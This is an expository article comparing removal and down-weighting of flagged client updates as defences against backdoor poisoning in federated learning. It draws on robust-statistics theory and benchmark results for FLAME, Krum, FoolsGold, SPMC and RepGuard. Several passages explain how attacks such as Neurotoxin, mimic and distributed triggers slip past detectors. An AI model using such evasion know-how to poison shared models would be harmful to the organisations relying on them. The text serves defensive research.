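If a detector's mistakes are random, a class is unlikely to lose all its clients in a round if a few hold it. Suppose r honest clients in the round have examples of the class, and the detector flags each independently with a probability of 31%. The chance that it removes all of them is 0.31^r, which is 31% for one client, 3% for three and 0.3% for five. Even a class held by only one client reaches the model in about two out of three rounds that include that client.

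If the detector's mistakes depend on the data, having more clients with similar data offers less protection, because the detector tends to flag them together. A server can check for this by recording how often it rejects each client. If mistakes are random and occur at a rate of 31%, an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds should have about 31 rejections, and seldom more than 40. A client with 90 is either malicious or honest with unusual data, and the server can't tell which from the count alone.

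Turning away honest clients does the most harm when there are few clients and each has data the others lack. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) studied four airline operators predicting how long their engines would last. Some operators had engines with one type of fault, and others had engines with two. Krum uses only one of the four operators' updates each round, so the other three contribute nothing. Its original guarantee also doesn't apply, because it requires at least five clients to withstand one attacker.

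Changing the operators' weights did little to help with their differences when all of them were honest, closing only about 10% of the gap in prediction error between training alone and training on pooled data. Personalization, in which operators share most of the network but keep their own final layers, closed about 70%. It did not stop a backdoor by itself, but together with Krum it reduced the attack success rate to 2.8%, from 94.9% under standard averaging, with a small loss of accuracy. An operator whose update the server rejects still has final layers trained on its own engines, though its update doesn't affect the shared part of the network in that round.

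## What has been proved about removing points versus reducing their weight?

The closest formal comparison of removing points with down-weighting them comes from robust mean estimation, a branch of statistics. The task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution from n sampled points, after an adversary has inspected them all and replaced a fraction ε of them with any values it chooses. In federated learning, the points would be client updates and ε would be the fraction of malicious clients.

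*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why judging points one at a time fails. If good points have a variance of 1 in each of d directions, an ordinary one lies about √d from the mean. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points can put them all at that distance in the same direction and shift the average by ε√d. With a million parameters and ε = 0.2, that is a shift of 200 standard deviations, although no single point is unusually far out. The geometric median, which RFA uses, can have an error of the same order.

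### The filter

Corrupted points that push in different directions mostly cancel out, so the estimator only has to catch groups that push the same way. To shift the average by δ along some direction, a share ε of the points must lie about δ/ε from the mean in that direction. This adds about δ²/ε to the variance there, which the estimator can measure. The filter algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Compute the average of the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
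2. If the variance in that direction is about what good data would produce, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove or down-weight the points with high scores, and go back to step 1.

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the average can be far from the true mean only if the variance is too large in some direction, so it is safe to stop at step 2. The filter may therefore keep corrupted points that do little harm.

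Step 4 also reduces the weight of good points. It works as long as the corrupted points hold at least half of the total score. Each point loses weight in proportion to its score, so the corrupted points together then lose at least as much as the good points. The corrupted points hold only a share ε of the weight, so the good points can't lose much more than that. Every version of the filter depends on this invariant.

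### One step on six numbers

Suppose the filter has found its direction, and the six points lie along it at 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 14. The point at 14 is corrupted. The five good points have a mean of 2, but the mean of all six is 4.

| Point | Score (squared distance from 4) | Chance of random removal | Weight after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 9 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 9 | 9% | 0.91 |
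| 2 | 4 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 6 | 4 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 14 (corrupted) | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns divide each score by the highest score. The corrupted point holds 100 of the 142 points of score, which meets the condition for step 4. Reweighting brings the average to 2.07 and reduces the variance from 23.7 to 4.5. The good points alone have a variance of 4.4, so the filter stops here.

The good point at 0 loses more weight than the one at 6, even though the one at 6 is farther from the true mean, because the corrupted point had pulled the average towards 6.

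### Random removal and reweighting

Diakonikolas and Kane compare three ways of carrying out step 4. In independent removal, the filter removes each point with its own probability, as in the third column of the table. It always removes the point at 14 and has a 64% chance of keeping all the good points. In randomised thresholding, the filter draws one random number between zero and the highest score and removes every point scoring at least that number. In this example, it removes the corrupted point alone 84% of the time and all six points 4% of the time. In deterministic reweighting, every point loses a fraction of its weight.

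The good points lose the same amount on average in all three, which is 0.42 of a point in the example. Reweighting takes exactly that, while the random versions may take nothing or several whole points. (Diakonikolas and Kane avoid the 4% disaster by scoring only the highest share ε of the points, which would leave just the 14 with a score.)

The error guarantees are also similar, but the invariant always holds under reweighting and holds only on average under random removal. For random removal in general, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the estimate is good with probability at least two thirds. If the filter removes points independently, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of corrupted points grows, so this guarantee is weak when there are only four attackers.

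Reweighting can be slower, because it may need as many steps as there are corrupted points. This matters for large datasets but hardly matters for a server with twenty updates. Diakonikolas and Kane also suggest that randomised thresholding may do better in practice because its results vary more, both for better and for worse.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, use reweighting in their main algorithm. They multiply each weight by (1 − score / highest score)ᵗ and choose the smallest t that brings the total score down to a set fraction. They also analyse a version that removes points at random, which has a slightly weaker guarantee because one run may remove a few more good points than corrupted ones. They limit this excess so that all the runs together remove good points amounting to at most a share 2ε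 of the data, and they state, without writing out the full proof, that the rest of the analysis still works. Their bounds for random removal are worse by logarithmic factors, and they know of no theoretical advantage to it.

The two treatments give such similar results because random removal is a form of weighting. Dong and colleagues note that a point's weight can be read as the probability that the filter has not yet removed it. Including a flagged client in three rounds out of ten gives it, on average, about the same influence as a weight of 0.3 in every round.

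This equivalence covers random removal with probability proportional to the score, not a fixed cut-off like the one-standard-deviation limit in AlignIns. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that a cut-off works for Gaussian data, because the known shape of the distribution's tails lets the filter find a threshold above which at least two thirds of the points are corrupted. When they assume only that the variance is bounded, deterministic removal seems to fall short of the best possible error, so they use random removal or reweighting. The theory also doesn't support giving every flagged update a fixed weight of 0.3, because the filter's weights depend on the scores and keep falling until the excess variance is gone.

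Even on Gaussian data, the standard filter has error of order ε√log(1/ε), while the best possible is of order ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* that the filter has to tolerate some excess variance, because a stricter one might remove too many good points from the tails. For means with few nonzero entries, they achieve error of order ε by filtering along many directions together, since a good point is rarely extreme in many directions at once. At ε = 0.2, the two orders differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

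### What carries over to client updates

Two ideas from these results also apply to federated learning. A server can look for a group of updates that push in one direction, since malicious clients with the same backdoor tend to push the same way. It can also accept some loss of honest clients' weight, provided that the attackers lose more. Much of the rest depends on conditions that federated learning doesn't meet.

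For data with bounded variance, the standard result needs on the order of d/ε points, which is more clients than a round has: about five million for a model with a million parameters and ε = 0.2. Dong and colleagues also treat a simpler problem, estimating the average of the good points actually present, which requires no minimum number of them. The error then depends on how much the good points vary in their most variable direction. At ε = 0.2, the constants for their full algorithm would give an error bound of about sixteen standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful, and their theorem applies only when ε is below some small constant.

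Honest updates also have different means. The filter treats excess variance as a sign of corruption, but a group of honest clients with the same dialect can be enough to produce the direction of largest variance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring performs poorly when the good data vary much more in some directions than in others. In their image experiment, they corrected for this by using about 5,000 other clean images to rescale the data. A server would need similar clean data, such as the root dataset in FLTrust.

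If the 14 in the six-number example came from an honest hospital with unusual patients and the 6 came from an attacker, the correct average would be 3.6. The filter would still return 2.07, which is much further from 3.6 than the 4 that plain averaging gives.

An attack can stay within the normal variance. If four of twenty clients each shift their update by one honest standard deviation in the same direction, they move the average by 0.2 standard deviations and add about 20% to the variance in that direction. The server could hardly notice this because the sixteen honest updates already differ from one another. Robust statistics treats an error this small as a success, since the goal is an estimate close to the true mean, but the shift may still be enough to plant a backdoor.

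The filter's guarantee covers one estimate, but training takes hundreds of rounds, and small biases from attackers can add up over them, as they did against norm clipping. To address this, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) has each client send a running average of its gradients. With the common weight of 0.9 on the previous average, this averages over about ten steps. Honest updates become less noisy, so a steady bias stands out more, but the differences that come from the clients' data remain.

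### When honest and malicious updates look the same

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a short proof that the difficulty of telling attackers from honest clients with rare data limits every rule. The proof can be illustrated with twenty clients, at most four of them attackers.

Suppose the model has one parameter, and sixteen clients send 0 while four send 1. If the four are attackers, the honest average is 0. But the four may be honest clients with rare data, and four of the sixteen may be attackers copying the majority. The honest clients then sent twelve zeros and four ones, which average 0.25. The table shows what happens when the server gives the clients that sent 1 a weight of λ and the others a weight of 1.

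| Weight of the four | Server's result | Error if the four are attackers | Error if the four are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FedAvg) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0 (removal) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two correct answers are 0.25 apart, so any single result must be off by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases. A better detector that looks only at the updates can't help, because the updates are identical in both cases. Down-weighting limits the worst error, while removal is exactly right in one case and off by the full 0.25 in the other.

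Karimireddy and colleagues prove a version of this limit for whole training runs. Let f of the n clients be malicious, and let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, however long it runs, there are honest clients and attackers for which the squared gradient of the honest clients' shared loss stays at least of order (f/n) × ζ². A gradient above zero means the model could still improve on the honest clients' data. The limit is zero only if there are no attackers or the honest clients' gradients are identical.

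### Robustness coefficients

*Fixing by Mixing* measures how close a particular rule comes to this limit. A rule has robustness coefficient κ (kappa, unrelated to FoolsGold's setting) if, for any n updates and any group of n − f of them,

‖server's result − group's average‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the group's updates from the group's average)

The condition has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. When sixteen clients all send 0, their spread is zero, so the result must be exactly 0. The definition therefore rules out giving the other four clients any weight above zero, including the compromise of 0.57. If those four clients were honest, the result is off by 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 and the honest spread is 0.1875, so κ must be at least 1/3. In general, κ can't be below f / (n − 2f) for any rule.

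The next table gives the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves, where r = f / (n − 2f). The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

| Rule | Proved coefficient | Four attackers among twenty | No attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (keeps one update) | 6(1 + r) | 8 | 6 |
| Geometric median (reduces weights) | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 4 |
| Median of each parameter | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 4 |
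| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 | 0 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0 |

Krum removes nearly every update and the geometric median only reduces weights, yet their coefficients are almost the same. Both guarantees are weak, because a server that could pick one honest client at random would have an average squared error equal to the spread, which is a coefficient of 1.

Only the trimmed mean's coefficient is zero when there are no attackers, because with f = 0 it drops nothing and becomes the plain average. The other three rules make errors even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of clients split almost evenly between −1 and +1. If ten clients send −1 and eleven send +1, the true average is about 0.05, but all three rules return 1, so the squared error is 0.91 times the spread.

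They found the same failure when training on handwritten digits, with twenty honest clients whose data differed and some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median of each parameter 80.4%. According to the researchers, the models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

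A rule that down-weights updates can also recover the plain average when nobody attacks, so this property doesn't depend on whether a rule removes updates or reduces their weight. In centred clipping, the server starts from a guess at the average and pulls any update beyond a set distance from that guess back to that distance. Karimireddy and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that this rule's error falls to zero as the share of attackers does, as long as that share is at most 10%. Centred clipping scored 98.8% in the digit test. But the right distance depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server doesn't know.

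### Averaging before judging

Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, can repair Krum and the two medians. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than single updates do, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With groups of two, four attackers among twenty clients can contaminate four of the ten averages.

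Krum and the geometric median then have an error that provably vanishes as the share of attackers falls to zero. But the group size has to suit the share of attackers. For Krum with four attackers among twenty clients, the theorem allows only groups of one, which means no averaging. In the digit test without attackers, groups of two raised Krum's accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%.

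*Fixing by Mixing* replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. Unlike random grouping, this reduces the spread by a guaranteed factor every time. With n = 20 and f = 4, Krum then selects an average of sixteen original updates, so the combination removes four clients. The geometric median instead produces a weighted average in which each client's influence depends on how many of the mixed updates include its own. The new coefficient is at most 8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1) for both, so removal and down-weighting again get nearly the same guarantee.

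Mixing improves the guarantee only when attackers are few. With one attacker among twenty, it lowers Krum's proved coefficient from 6.3 to 3.1, but with four it raises the coefficient from 8 to 18. These coefficients are upper limits, and the measured results were quite different. In a test with seventeen clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven digit data, mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy over five attacks from 10.2% to 70.1%, although the proved coefficient got worse. Without mixing, the trimmed mean had a better coefficient than the geometric median, 3.9 against 8.3, but its lowest accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 57.9%.

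An attacker can also exploit this limit. In the mimic attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, and no filter can tell the copies from the original. With five attackers among 25 clients, plain averaging gives that client's update 24% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would have among the 20 honest clients. Accuracy on non-IID digits was still 92.7% under plain averaging, but fell to 78.9% under the geometric median and 37.3% under Krum. Bucketing raised accuracy to 91.2% for the geometric median and 53.2% for Krum.

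### A way around the limit, and why it doesn't reach backdoors

Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can avoid the limit if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training succeeds, so honest clients' updates become more alike and attacks become easier to detect. The proof requires the honest gradients to differ from their average by only a small fraction of that average's length. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the theorem's unspecified constant is taken to be 1, that fraction is 29%. Clients with very different data are unlikely to meet this condition early in training.

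This result, like the coefficients, concerns how well the model performs on honest clients' data. A backdoor barely affects that performance, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested on clean images. A model large enough to fit every honest example can usually fit the attacker's triggered examples too, so training could reach the theorem's optimum with the backdoor fully working. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis and describe them as an open problem.

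## What do side-by-side experiments show?

None of these theorems covers backdoors, so comparing removal and down-weighting requires experiments. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each tested several defences against the same attacks, and their results conflict. FLAME, for example, nearly eliminated the backdoor in one study and did worse than no defence in another.

### Twenty clients in every round

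In May 2026 Abacha and colleagues compared seven published defences with FedAvg and with their own method. All twenty clients, four of them malicious, took part in each of 100 rounds. Each attacker put the trigger on 30% of its examples and made five passes over its data per round, while honest clients made two. The parameter alpha, which controls how unevenly the data are divided among clients, was 0.5.

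The researchers ran three attacks. In the full-trigger attack, every malicious client trains on the whole trigger. In the distributed attack, each trains on one piece of the trigger, and the pieces combine in the shared model. Neurotoxin confines each malicious update to parameters that honest clients rarely change, so later honest training is less likely to erase the backdoor. The table shows averages over the three attacks. The last column comes from a rerun with IID data.

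| Defence | Treatment | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-10 ASR, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 90.1% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.7% |
| FLAME | Removes, clips and adds noise | 83.3% | 1.8% | 56.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| AlignIns | Removes and clips | 87.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| FedGrad | Removes | 81.7% | 33.9% | 55.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% |
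| Snowball | Removes | 54.9% | 5.1% | 44.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| FLShield | Removes | 89.9% | 76.0% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| FoolsGold | Reduces weights | 86.3% | 25.9% | 66.4% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| SPMC | Reduces weights | 89.7% | 79.4% | 69.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped the backdoor but lost a lot of accuracy, while the two down-weighting rules kept more accuracy but blocked less of the backdoor. This pattern doesn't hold for all removal methods. FLShield, a filter in which trusted participants test updates on held-out data, did about as badly as SPMC.

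The averages also hide large differences between attacks. FoolsGold's average attack success rate (ASR) of 25.9% on CIFAR-10 combines 70.4% for the full trigger, 5.7% for the distributed attack and 1.5% for Neurotoxin. The distributed attack was weaker even without a defense, reaching 46.4% under FedAvg, while the other two exceeded 99%.

The paper reports that FLAME was less accurate than the team's own defence by 4.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.93 on CIFAR-100. Compared with FedAvg, FLAME lost 6.75 and 13.0 points.

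Abacha and colleagues attribute the loss to over-filtering, but their other results suggest that it is only part of the cause. With IID data, where no honest client is unusual, FLAME still lost 11.5 points on CIFAR-100. AlignIns is a rough control because it also filters and then clips to the median length, but adds no noise. Under Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, AlignIns rejected 28.9% of honest clients and FLAME rejected 31.9%, yet AlignIns reached 63.5% accuracy and FLAME 57.0%. FLAME's noise likely caused much of this gap, although the two filters may have rejected different clients.

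FoolsGold's success on IID data is surprising because the method penalises similar updates, and honest clients' updates should be most similar when their data are. The attackers' data are also similar in that case, so their updates probably resembled one another even more closely than the honest ones did. With an alpha of 0.5, each attacker has its own mix of classes, which may have disguised the shared backdoor.

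### Whom the detectors caught

Abacha and colleagues also report the shares of malicious clients (D) and honest clients (F) that each defence flagged. FLAME's F was about 32% and hardly changed across datasets and attacks, probably because of FLAME's own rule. With twenty clients, the smallest cluster that FLAME accepts has eleven members. If the server keeps exactly eleven clients, all honest, it rejects five of the sixteen honest clients, or 31.25%. FLAME therefore seems to have kept the fewest clients it could in almost every round, however similar the honest ones were.

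Results for the other filters test the condition derived earlier, that removal lowers the malicious share only if D exceeds F. FedGrad, which flags clients by comparing their last-layer updates, and AlignIns were each tested against three attacks on four datasets, for 24 cases in total. In the 14 cases where D exceeded F, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 5.1%. In nine of the other ten, it was at least 87.8%.

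The table shows seven cases. The malicious share is calculated from D and F, assuming the rates were the same in every round.

| Defence, dataset and attack | D | F | Malicious share after removal | ASR | ASR under FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGrad, CIFAR-10, full trigger | 100% | 71.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 99.8% |
| FedGrad, CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 1.0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| AlignIns, CIFAR-100, full trigger | 100% | 6.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
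| AlignIns, CIFAR-10, full trigger | 33.5% | 40.3% | 21.8% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| AlignIns, CIFAR-10, distributed | 35.0% | 42.2% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 46.4% |
| AlignIns, MNIST, distributed | 81.2% | 41.2% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 99.2% |
| FLShield, MNIST, full trigger | 22.8% | 1.8% | 16.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

FedGrad's failure against Neurotoxin would be hard to notice from accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 model still classified 82.3% of them correctly, even though attackers had supplied nearly all of the model. In the full-trigger test, FedGrad removed every attacker, but the model's accuracy was lower, at 80.9%, probably because FedGrad had also rejected most of the honest clients.

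The one exception is AlignIns under the distributed attack on CIFAR-10. Its filter slightly raised the malicious share, yet the attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 1.0%. Clipping could explain this, since Xu and colleagues found that it accounted for much of AlignIns's protection in their tests. The filter may also have caught every attacker in some rounds, which the average rates would not show.

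FLShield shows that flagging malicious clients far more often than honest ones is not enough to stop an attack. On MNIST, its filter did this but only lowered the malicious share from 20% to 16.4%, and the attack succeeded almost every time. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the same filter caught 99.0% of the attackers using the full trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.3%. It caught only 6.8% of those using Neurotoxin, and the ASR was 98.8%. Flagged clients were treated the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the detector.

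### A hundred clients, ten at a time

Dao and colleagues released the first version of their BackFed benchmark in July 2025. Its CIFAR-10 tests used ten of the 100 clients in each round. The model first trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers. Each defence then ran for 300 more rounds without attackers, followed by a 300-round attack. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

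| Defence | Treatment | Fixed trigger | Distributed trigger | Edge-case images | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% |
| Krum | Keeps one update | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Removes | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| FLAME | Removes, clips and adds noise | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks long updates | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% |
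| RFA | Reduces weights | 81.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% |
| FoolsGold | Reduces weights | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100.0% |

Seven of the thirteen defences that Dao and colleagues tested did worse than FedAvg against a fixed backdoor trigger. IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its triggers, had an attack success rate of 100% against every defence in their table.

Multi-Krum detected attackers best, with precision and recall (the true-positive rate) of about 83% on each attack. Its precision and recall are always equal because the researchers gave it the number of attackers in each round, and it flagged exactly that many updates. FLAME was not given this number, and adding it would not be simple because FLAME's clustering has no setting for it.

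Even with that information, Multi-Krum did poorly on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset where 30 of 3,550 clients took part in each round. Its recall on the fixed trigger fell from 83.0% on CIFAR-10 to 26.3% on FEMNIST. DeepSight, which inspects each client's model before clustering, rose from 10.4% to 93.7%. The ranking of detectors on one dataset was nearly the reverse of the ranking on the other.

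RFA and FoolsGold may have done poorly because of the server learning rate rather than their weights. When Dao and colleagues raised this rate under FedAvg, the backdoor took hold faster during the attack and faded faster afterwards. RFA and FoolsGold show both effects. After the attack on CIFAR-10 ended, the ASR for the fixed trigger stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg but only 70 under RFA and 30 under FoolsGold. The researchers set the server learning rate to 0.1 for the defences that use one. If some of the other rules took full-sized steps, their models would have learned everything faster, including the backdoor.

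The attacks also need checking. The published code for A3FL allowed poisoned images to contain pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. In a later version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their published results.

### Why FLAME caught attackers in one study and missed them in the other

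FLAME flagged at least 99.8% of malicious clients in tests by Abacha and colleagues but flagged 11.5% in the fixed-trigger test by Dao and colleagues. Both teams used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network, an alpha of 0.5 and attackers who poisoned about 30% of their examples.

FLAME rejected a similar proportion of clients in both studies. In Abacha and colleagues' tests, it rejected about nine of twenty. In the other study, its precision of 4.1% and recall of 11.5% imply that it rejected about four of the ten clients in rounds that contained an attacker, assuming the researchers pooled their counts over all such rounds. The rejected clients included about 47% of the honest ones. Rejecting four clients at random would have caught about 40% of the attackers. FLAME caught only 11.5%, so the malicious updates must usually have been closer to the centre of the group than the honest ones were.

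Several differences between the studies could have moved the attackers towards the centre:

| | Abacha and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients in a round | Always 4 of 20 | Usually 0 to 2 of 10 |
| Images per client | About 2,500 on average | At most 500 |
| Model when the attack began | Early in a 100-round run | Trained for 2,300 rounds |
| FedAvg accuracy | 90.1% | 74.0% before the attack |

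The amount of data each client has and how long the model has trained probably matter most. Honest clients with few images send noisy updates, and once a model has stopped improving, their updates contain little besides noise and each client's peculiarities. The honest updates then point in many directions, so a backdoored update can fall in the middle of them. In Abacha and colleagues' tests, the attackers made extra passes over their data, which may also have pushed their updates away from the honest ones.

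Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is only a guess. A faulty copy of FLAME could also be the cause, but the version used by Dao and colleagues caught 69.4% of fixed-trigger attackers on FEMNIST, so it could detect attackers in some conditions.

The results for Krum conflict too. Nguyen and colleagues found that Krum and FoolsGold often left the ASR at 100%, but Krum was among the best defences in BackFed's repeated attacks. The type of attack may explain the difference. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.8% under Krum when attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round. The malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, which gave them good Krum scores.

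### The dispute over SPMC

SPMC defends well against sophisticated attacks without losing accuracy on the main task, according to He and colleagues. In Abacha and colleagues' tests, however, it performed almost the same as FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, its average attack success rate was 79.4%, compared with 81.9% for FedAvg, and its accuracy was within half a point of FedAvg's.

SPMC flagged 1.0% of malicious clients and 7.2% of honest ones under all three attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 1.0% of both groups under every attack. These results suggest that something went wrong, because a detector that reacted to the updates would be unlikely to give the same two rates in nine different experiments.

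The flagging rates of 1.0% for malicious clients and 7.2% for honest ones would result if the server counted all twenty clients as flagged in one round and exactly one honest client as flagged in each of the other 99. Over 100 rounds, the four malicious clients can be flagged 400 times and the sixteen honest clients 1,600 times, so the rates would be 4/400 and 115/1,600. The reported rates may therefore reflect how the researchers converted SPMC's weights into flags, and are weak evidence of whether SPMC detected the attacks.

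The ASR does not depend on that conversion, so it needs a separate explanation. SPMC compares whole models, and one round of local training changes a model only slightly. If an update is perpendicular to the model and a tenth as long, the cosine between the old and new models is still 0.995. Unless the rule magnifies these small differences, every client gets nearly the same weight and the result is nearly the same as FedAvg.

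The two teams may also have tested different methods. Abacha and colleagues describe SPMC as forming coalitions of mutually consistent clients, whereas He and colleagues compare each client with all the others combined. Abacha and colleagues also mention only the weighting on the server, while He and colleagues' conference slides present self-purification on the clients as the other half of the method. If the tests omitted self-purification, they evaluated a weaker defence than the published one, although malicious clients could skip that step anyway.

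Tusar and Sazid had a similar problem with P4P, a 2026 defence for network-intrusion detection. They rebuilt it from its published description because the code was not public. Their version had an ASR of at least 99% on two datasets and classified traffic no better than FedAvg, although the original paper reported gains. Tusar and Sazid attributed this to settings missing from the description and drew no conclusion about P4P itself. The dispute over SPMC should be easier to settle because both teams have published their code.

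### Filtering first, then weighting

An October 2026 study by Tusar and Sazid compares FLTrust with a new defence called RepGuard, which combines removing updates with weighting them unequally. The study divided network-traffic data among ten clients, two of them malicious. The malicious clients planted a backdoor that made hostile traffic look harmless, and they sent reversed updates to damage the model.

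RepGuard's server trains a reference model on at least 1,024 clean examples of its own. It scores each client's model on those examples by its accuracy and by how closely its internal features and outputs resemble the reference model's. The server keeps the six highest-scoring of the ten clients and raises their scores to a power to get their weights. It then mixes the weighted average with its own update, a step called root anchoring. The filter always removes four clients, so even when it catches both attackers, it removes two honest clients.

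The researchers ran every test with six random seeds. They varied the strength of the trigger, which adds a fixed amount to some features of the traffic, and found that the defences worked only against weak triggers. At a strength of 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% under FedAvg, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. At strengths of 2 or more, it was near 100% under all three.

They then fixed the strength at 1 and varied how much the clients' data differed.

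| Defence | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.3 | Alpha 1 | Alpha 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

RepGuard had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than FLTrust in every column, though the gap was small at an alpha of 10, where the clients' data were nearly alike. Results varied widely between seeds, and RepGuard's ASR had a standard deviation of 31 points at an alpha of 0.1. The gap to FLTrust at that alpha was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.008) but narrowly missed significance in another (p = 0.06).

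When Tusar and Sazid removed root anchoring in an ablation, the attack success rate rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. They call anchoring the dominant source of robustness among the parts that don't rely on knowing the trigger. The standard deviations were 28 and 36 points, so with six seeds the difference could be partly chance. Anchoring also lowered the F1 score averaged over classes, from 0.682 to 0.655.

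Root anchoring gives part of the total weight to an update that the server knows is clean, which shrinks every client's influence by the same factor. If that update gets a fifth of the weight, the malicious share falls by a fifth even if the detector misses every attacker. RepGuard's lead over FLTrust may therefore come as much from this use of clean data as from RepGuard's filter, since FLTrust uses clean data only to score and rescale the clients' updates.

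A better defence can raise the ASR by producing a better model. On the NF-ToN-IoT dataset, the ASR with the strong trigger was 33% under FedAvg and about 100% under every defence. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% to a weak classifier. The reversed updates presumably damaged the undefended model so much that it learned neither the traffic nor the trigger well.

Results from several seeds also show how misleading a single run can be. At an alpha of 0.1, RepGuard's attack success rate was 36% in a pilot with three seeds but 48% with six. The pilot also suggested a significant advantage on another dataset that disappeared with more runs. Abacha and colleagues and Dao and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, with no measure of spread. The largest gaps in their tables, of 70 or 80 points, are unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of ten points could be.

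### Changing one thing at a time

The distributed attack's inventors compared several attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with one attacker who had the whole trigger. They concluded that splitting the trigger made the backdoor stronger, but their comparison also changed the number of attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the two changes in 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

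Abacha and colleagues tested the full-trigger and distributed attacks with four attackers each. Under FedAvg, the distributed attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about as strong on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so splitting the trigger brought no advantage. This fits the finding that the distributed attack's advantage had come mostly from its extra attackers. Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on the pieces of a trigger often responds to a single piece, with a median success rate 86% as high as the full trigger's. The 1.0% attack success rate reported for the distributed attack under AlignIns may therefore understate the remaining backdoor if the test images carried only the full trigger.

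Comparisons of defences also change several things at once. Switching from FLAME to FoolsGold changes the detector, replaces removal with reduced weights, and takes away clipping and noise.

Comparing Krum with Multi-Krum is closer to a controlled test, because both use the same scores and differ mainly in how many updates they keep. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, Krum, which keeps only one update, had a lower ASR than Multi-Krum in four of the five attacks, including 31.9% instead of 60.5% against A3FL. In the attack-free FEMNIST test, Krum's accuracy was 4.3 points lower than Multi-Krum's. Both rules remove updates, so the comparison shows the effect of a stricter cut-off but does not test partial weights.

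None of the three studies compared removing flagged updates with giving them a smaller weight, using the same detector on the same unaltered updates. However, the detection rates from Abacha and colleagues allow an estimate of the malicious share under each method. With FLAME's rates, removing flagged updates would leave almost no malicious share, while giving them a weight of 0.3 would leave 8.8%.

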